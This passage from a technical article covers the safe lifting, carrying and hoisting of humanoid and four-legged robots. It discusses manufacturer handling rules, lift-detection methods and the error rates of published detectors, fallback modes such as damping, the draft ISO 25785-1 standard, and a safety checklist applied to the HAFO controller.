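| 3. Lower the robot | Until the feet touch and the body is stable | Both feet down, someone steadying it, rope slack | Until it stands on the ground |
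| 4. Start the walking controller | Robot marches in place | Robot stands by itself | Robot follows the joystick |
| 5. Release the rope | After switching to standing | Already slack | Not stated |

In the first three steps, the joints resist motion or hold set positions, so a robot swinging on the rope doesn't try to regain its balance.

A partial lift is harder to avoid during shutdown. On the H1, the operator reattaches the rope, raises the hook until the rope is tight, and only then switches to damping mode. The rope therefore briefly carries some of the robot's weight while the robot is still balancing. Switching to damping first would make the robot sink before the rope could hold it. AgiBot's operators avoid the problem by returning the A2 to fixed joint positions before they lift it.

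Software can enforce part of the startup order. According to Booster Robotics' *K1 Instruction Manual* (2025), the K1, a small humanoid, cannot go directly from damping to walking and must first enter a mode that holds a standing pose. *Handling the Robots*, a guide by B-Human, a robot-soccer team that uses the K1 and the larger T1, describes a further check that keeps the robot out of walking mode until it meets certain conditions, such as being upright. A robot on a hoist is usually upright too, so the software would also have to check the load on its feet to tell whether it is standing on the ground.

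### Rules about lifting and touching

Several manufacturers forbid lifting a robot while it is balancing. Booster Robotics writes "DO NOT lift K1 while under WALK mode" and allows people to touch only the handle in that mode. B-Human calls lifting a robot in walking mode "prohibited and dangerous", even if it is standing still, because its learned policies "might start harmful motions without ground contact".

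The rule also applies to four-legged robots. Boston Dynamics' *Safe Handling for Spot* tells users to power Spot off first because it "may flail its legs in an attempt to control its balance". Unitree's *GO1 User Manual* (2021) forbids lifting the Go1 in sport mode because of possible "unpredictable actions". For its G1 humanoid, Unitree (2024) writes, "Do not touch the robot during movement or transportation!" UBTECH prohibits carrying its humanoid while the power is on.

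These warnings are good evidence that manufacturers know about the problem. They don't show how often it happens, and a company may forbid something mainly to limit its liability.

Other instructions require people to hold a robot while it moves. AgiBot's *Startup Guide* for the X2 requires an operator to pull on the rear handle as the robot gets up from a stool, and MYBOTSHOP requires someone to brace the H1 from behind when it stands up from a chair. Developers can't treat a hand on the robot's back as misuse when it is part of the official procedure.

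Modes with similar names can also behave differently. Booster Robotics says that the K1 in preparation mode strongly resists any change of posture and can stand without help. In B-Human's guide, the corresponding mode has low stiffness, is meant for carrying the robot, and lets it fall if nobody holds it. Someone who learned the rules for one system could be hurt by a robot running the other software.

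Hardware can make some mistakes less likely. Spot has a handle at each hip, and Boston Dynamics recommends that two people lift it with clenched fists, because even a powered-off leg can pinch fingers. A load sensor on a hoist could keep the policy from running while the rope is tight. Neither would stop a customer from grabbing a robot's arm in a restaurant, and procedures wouldn't help much either, because the customer would not have read them.

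### How a robot could tell that someone has lifted it

The simplest sign is that the feet no longer carry the robot's weight. Many robots lack good foot sensors, but *Contact-Anchored Proprioceptive Odometry for Legged and Wheel-Legged Robots* (2026) uses a common substitute, estimating the force on each foot from the joint torques and counting the foot as touching the ground when the vertical force passes a threshold.

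A rule based only on the feet confuses lifting with jumping. An accelerometer can separate them, because it reads 9.81 metres per second squared when the robot is at rest and zero when the robot is in free fall. Multiplied by the mass, the reading gives the total force holding the robot up. Subtracting the force on the feet leaves the part that comes from somewhere else:

$$F_{\text{other}} = m\,a_z - \sum_i F_i$$

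Here $m$ is the robot's mass, $a_z$ the vertical accelerometer reading and $F_i$ the upward force on foot $i$. The table applies this to a 35 kg robot and compares it with a rule that raises an alarm when the feet carry less than a fifth of the robot's weight.

| Situation | Force on feet | $a_z$ | Feet-only rule | $F_{\text{other}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 343 N | 9.81 | No alarm | 0 N |
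| In the air during a jump | 0 N | 0 | False alarm | 0 N |
| Hanging still | 0 N | 9.81 | Alarm | 343 N |
| Person carries a third of the weight | 229 N | 9.81 | Missed | 114 N |

Waiting half a second before raising the alarm would also prevent a false alarm during a 20 cm jump, which lasts 0.4 seconds. But a lifted robot could then kick for 25 control steps before the alarm, and the partial lift would still go undetected.

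The combined estimate is less exact in practice. If the robot carries a 3 kg load that the software doesn't know about, the helper's 114 newtons look like 85. The estimate is also off when the legs swing quickly, because the torso's acceleration then differs from that of the whole robot. *Proprioceptive Simultaneous Base and Terrain Elevation Estimation for Legged Robot Locomotion* (2026) describes contact thresholds as unreliable when loads change or feet slip, so it compares the force on each foot with the average over all feet. This helps identify which legs are supporting the robot, but it would probably miss a person supporting half the robot's weight evenly, since the ratios stay the same.

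Accelerometers on the legs have a different weakness. *DogLegs* (2025) treats a foot as touching the ground when it stops accelerating. A foot hanging motionless in the air isn't accelerating either, so this test alone would probably count it as touching the ground.

Developers can record a robot being lifted more easily than they can simulate the people lifting it. *Proprioceptive Invariant Robot State Estimation* (2023) used recordings of the four-legged Mini Cheetah "walking in the air" to teach a network to recognize missing ground contact. The controller still needs a way to respond when the network detects this.

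Sony's small robot dogs have long been able to detect when someone picks them up. Sony (2003) describes a mode that AIBO enters when it is picked up quickly, which suggests that a slow lift could go undetected. Sony's *Pick-up condition* warns that pressing two or more paw switches makes a held AIBO respond as if it were on the floor, and it may start walking. According to Sony's *Picking up and taking aibo to somewhere else*, the current model relaxes all its joints when it senses a lift. These pages give no error rates for lift detection.

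### Published detectors and their error rates

General detectors look for anything unusual instead of a particular event. *RAPT* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to reconstruct a G1's sensor readings during normal simulated runs and to estimate how much each reading normally varies. On the real robot, an alarm goes off if a single reading, or the full set of readings, is far less likely than any in three minutes of normal operation.

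*Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2026) predicts whether a separate balancing policy could still return a G1 to standing within three seconds. If the predicted outcome is poor or very uncertain, the balancing policy takes over. *SafeFall* and *Standing Tall* (2025) also predict falls.

| Detector | Test | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
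| Munn and colleagues, with limits on each reading | Real G1, 78 runs | 56 of 63 abnormal runs | 1 in 15 normal runs |
| Earlier detector (LSTM-VAE) | Same runs | 18 of 63 | 2 in 15 |
| Feng and colleagues | Simulated G1 | All eventual falls | None in undisturbed walking |
| *SafeFall* | Real G1, pushes | Not comparable | None |
| *Standing Tall* | Real two-legged robot, 14 faults | 7 judged likely to cause a fall | Unknown |

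Munn's detector is much better than the earlier one, but 15 normal runs are too few to measure false alarms well. One false alarm in 15 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 32%. The abnormal runs included pushes, collisions, extra loads and motor failures, but Munn and colleagues don't list lifting or holding.

False alarms are hard to count when a detector's predictions change how the robot is controlled. In the *Standing Tall* tests, a recovery controller took over whenever the detector predicted a fall, so nobody could see whether the robot would have fallen otherwise. Feng and colleagues avoided this problem by also simulating the robot without their monitor. With pushes lasting up to 0.3 seconds, 12.2% of robots fell without the monitor and 8.9% fell with it. The monitor took over in 20.2% of trials, so in at least 8% of trials it interrupted a policy that would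 probably have recovered anyway.

That monitor could also respond wrongly when the robot is lifted. It counts the robot as recovered only if the torso is close to its normal standing height, so holding the robot well above the floor would probably set it off. The balancing policy, which also learned to balance on a floor, would then take over. Even a correct alarm could therefore start the movements that the developer wanted to prevent.

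Even good safeguards miss some cases. If staff lift a robot 2,500 times a year and forget to switch off the policy once in 200 lifts (an invented rate), the policy will be active during about 12 lifts a year. A detector that misses one in nine, as Munn's did with other disturbances, would miss one or two of those lifts, or about 140 a year for a company with 100 robots. The miss rate for lifting could be much higher or lower.

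### What should take over from the policy

Damping mode is the usual fallback. Booster Robotics describes joints that resist a change of position without trying to hold one, and the K1 enters this state automatically when it falls or exceeds a joint limit. In the joint controller's formula, the spring gain $K_p$ and the target speed are zero, which leaves

$$u = -K_d\,\dot{q}$$

The robot sinks more slowly with a higher $K_d$. If each knee of a 35 kg humanoid supports about 26 newton metres, it turns at 1.3 radians per second with a $K_d$ of 20, so bending by 90 degrees takes 1.2 seconds. With a $K_d$ of 5, it takes 0.3 seconds, which is closer to a collapse. MYBOTSHOP describes the H1 as lowering itself slowly in damping mode.

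Freezing means holding the joints at their current angles. A yielding policy keeps the robot balanced but lets it give way when someone pushes or pulls it. The table shows where each behavior could hurt someone.

| | Robot on a hoist | Robot in a person's arms | Robot standing beside a child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damping | Loose legs can swing or pinch | Weight shifts onto the carrier, joints can close on fingers | Robot can sink or topple onto the child |
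| Freezing | Robot can topple if someone lowers it and lets go | Stiff limbs press on the carrier, a trapped finger stays trapped | Robot can topple like a pole if it was in mid-step |
| Yielding policy | May kick if it has never trained in the air | May step or kick once the feet leave the floor | Can step on the child or bump into them |

Damping is clearly the best choice on a hoist, because the rope already carries the weight, and it is usually best for a carried robot too. But if a person is supporting only a third of the robot's weight, the load could jump from 114 newtons to as much as 343 when the legs give way, so the robot should warn the person first, for example with a sound.

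Beside a child, the order is probably reversed. A rigid 1.3-metre robot that topples like a uniform pole reaches the ground with its head moving at $\sqrt{3 \times 9.81 \times 1.3} \approx 6.2$ metres per second. Damping makes the fall less rigid but doesn't prevent it. Until the child moves away, it is safer for the robot to stop its task and keep balancing, with slow movements and low arm stiffness. This requires a policy that can stay balanced even if the child pulls on an arm.

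B-Human tells people to keep their hands and heads above the robot's height and warns that the lower legs can injure or even sever fingers. Many humanoids are taller than a small child, so a child standing near one could break this rule. Sony's *Notes on use* recommends keeping even aibo out of reach of small children.

Some fallbacks mainly protect the robot. The policy in *SafeFall* learned to brace a falling G1 on its elbows and turn its wrists away from the ground. This reduces damage to the robot, but it could drive an elbow into someone underneath.

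The controller also needs a rule for switching back. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a four-legged robot left its recovery policy only when a simple model predicted it would stay out of danger for a set time. This rule prevents rapid switching between the two policies. The robot fell fewer than five times in 115 minutes of real-world training. For a lifted robot, a similar rule could require steady weight on both feet and a person's confirmation. Without the confirmation, the robot could start walking when its feet brush the floor as someone lowers it.

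### Safety standards in late 2026

No published ISO standard specifically covers industrial robots that must keep balancing to stay upright. When BSI, the British standards body, recorded a proposal for one, it explained why existing standards are not enough. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes these robots, the standard for industrial robots omits the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482, which covers robots such as those for personal care, doesn't apply to industrial workplaces.

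The proposed standard is ISO 25785-1. Serbia's standards institute listed it as a working draft in June 2025. It has since become a committee draft, the stage at which national bodies comment on the text. DIN, the German standards body, began a project in March 2026 to adopt it as a German and European standard. As of early December 2026, no stage beyond committee draft appears to have been made public, so manufacturers can't yet certify a robot to a finished version.

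According to ISO's public summary, the standard covers hazards in intended use and in misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee. Lifting a powered robot should count as foreseeable misuse, since so many manuals forbid it, but the summary doesn't mention lifting, carrying or hoists. The standard excludes places open to the public and robots whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's control. A dancing robot in a restaurant would fall outside it, and so might a humanoid that an engineer steers with a joystick.

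For other settings, the summary refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482. The new edition of the industrial-robot standard doesn't fill this gap because it excludes uses where the public or children have access (ISO, 2025).

### A checklist for one published controller

A developer can ask five questions about each condition. Did training include it, and with how much force? Has anyone tested it on a real robot? What prevents it? How often does the detector miss it or raise a false alarm? What does the robot do next, and has anyone measured how hard the robot presses on a person?

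A developer can reasonably leave a condition out of training if both prevention and detection are reliable and someone has tested the fallback in that condition. If normal use requires people to hold the robot, the developer can't prevent this and should train and test for it.

The table applies this to HAFO, the controller that Dong and colleagues trained to hang from a rope. It is a favourable example because few other controllers were trained for suspension at all. "Not stated" means the paper's description does not include that item.

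| Condition | In training | Tested | Prevented | Detected | Safe fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hung from a rope | Yes, virtual spring | Yes, simulation and real G1 | Not applicable, intended use | By the policy itself, error rate not stated | Trained to keep its legs still, separate fallback not stated |
| Carried by two people | Not stated | Video of carrying, no measurements | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
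| Held by one arm | Partly, random forces on the hands | Partly, 10 to 50 N on the hands in simulation | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Leg caught | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Pulled by a strap | Partly, spring pull at varied points | Partly, rope tests and brief thrusts | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The simulated thrusts applied 250 newtons for 0.2 seconds, enough to change the speed of a 35 kg robot by about 1.4 metres per second. They were far stronger than the usual training push, but a strap can pull for much longer.

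Researchers rarely publish their handling rules, so a blank row doesn't mean that the laboratory was careless. Dong and colleagues set out to make a robot work on ropes, not to certify it for use around people. Anyone who wants to use HAFO outside a laboratory would still have to fill in the table.

The caught leg is the largest gap, and copying a fallback from another robot could be dangerous. Sony's *Pick-up condition, Jam condition, Station mode* describes an AIBO that loosens all its joints when something jams one of them, to protect people's fingers. A standing G1 that did this could fall on the person trying to free it. The developer could instead reduce the stiffness of only the caught leg while the robot balances on the other, and test this first in simulation and then with the robot on a slack safety rope.
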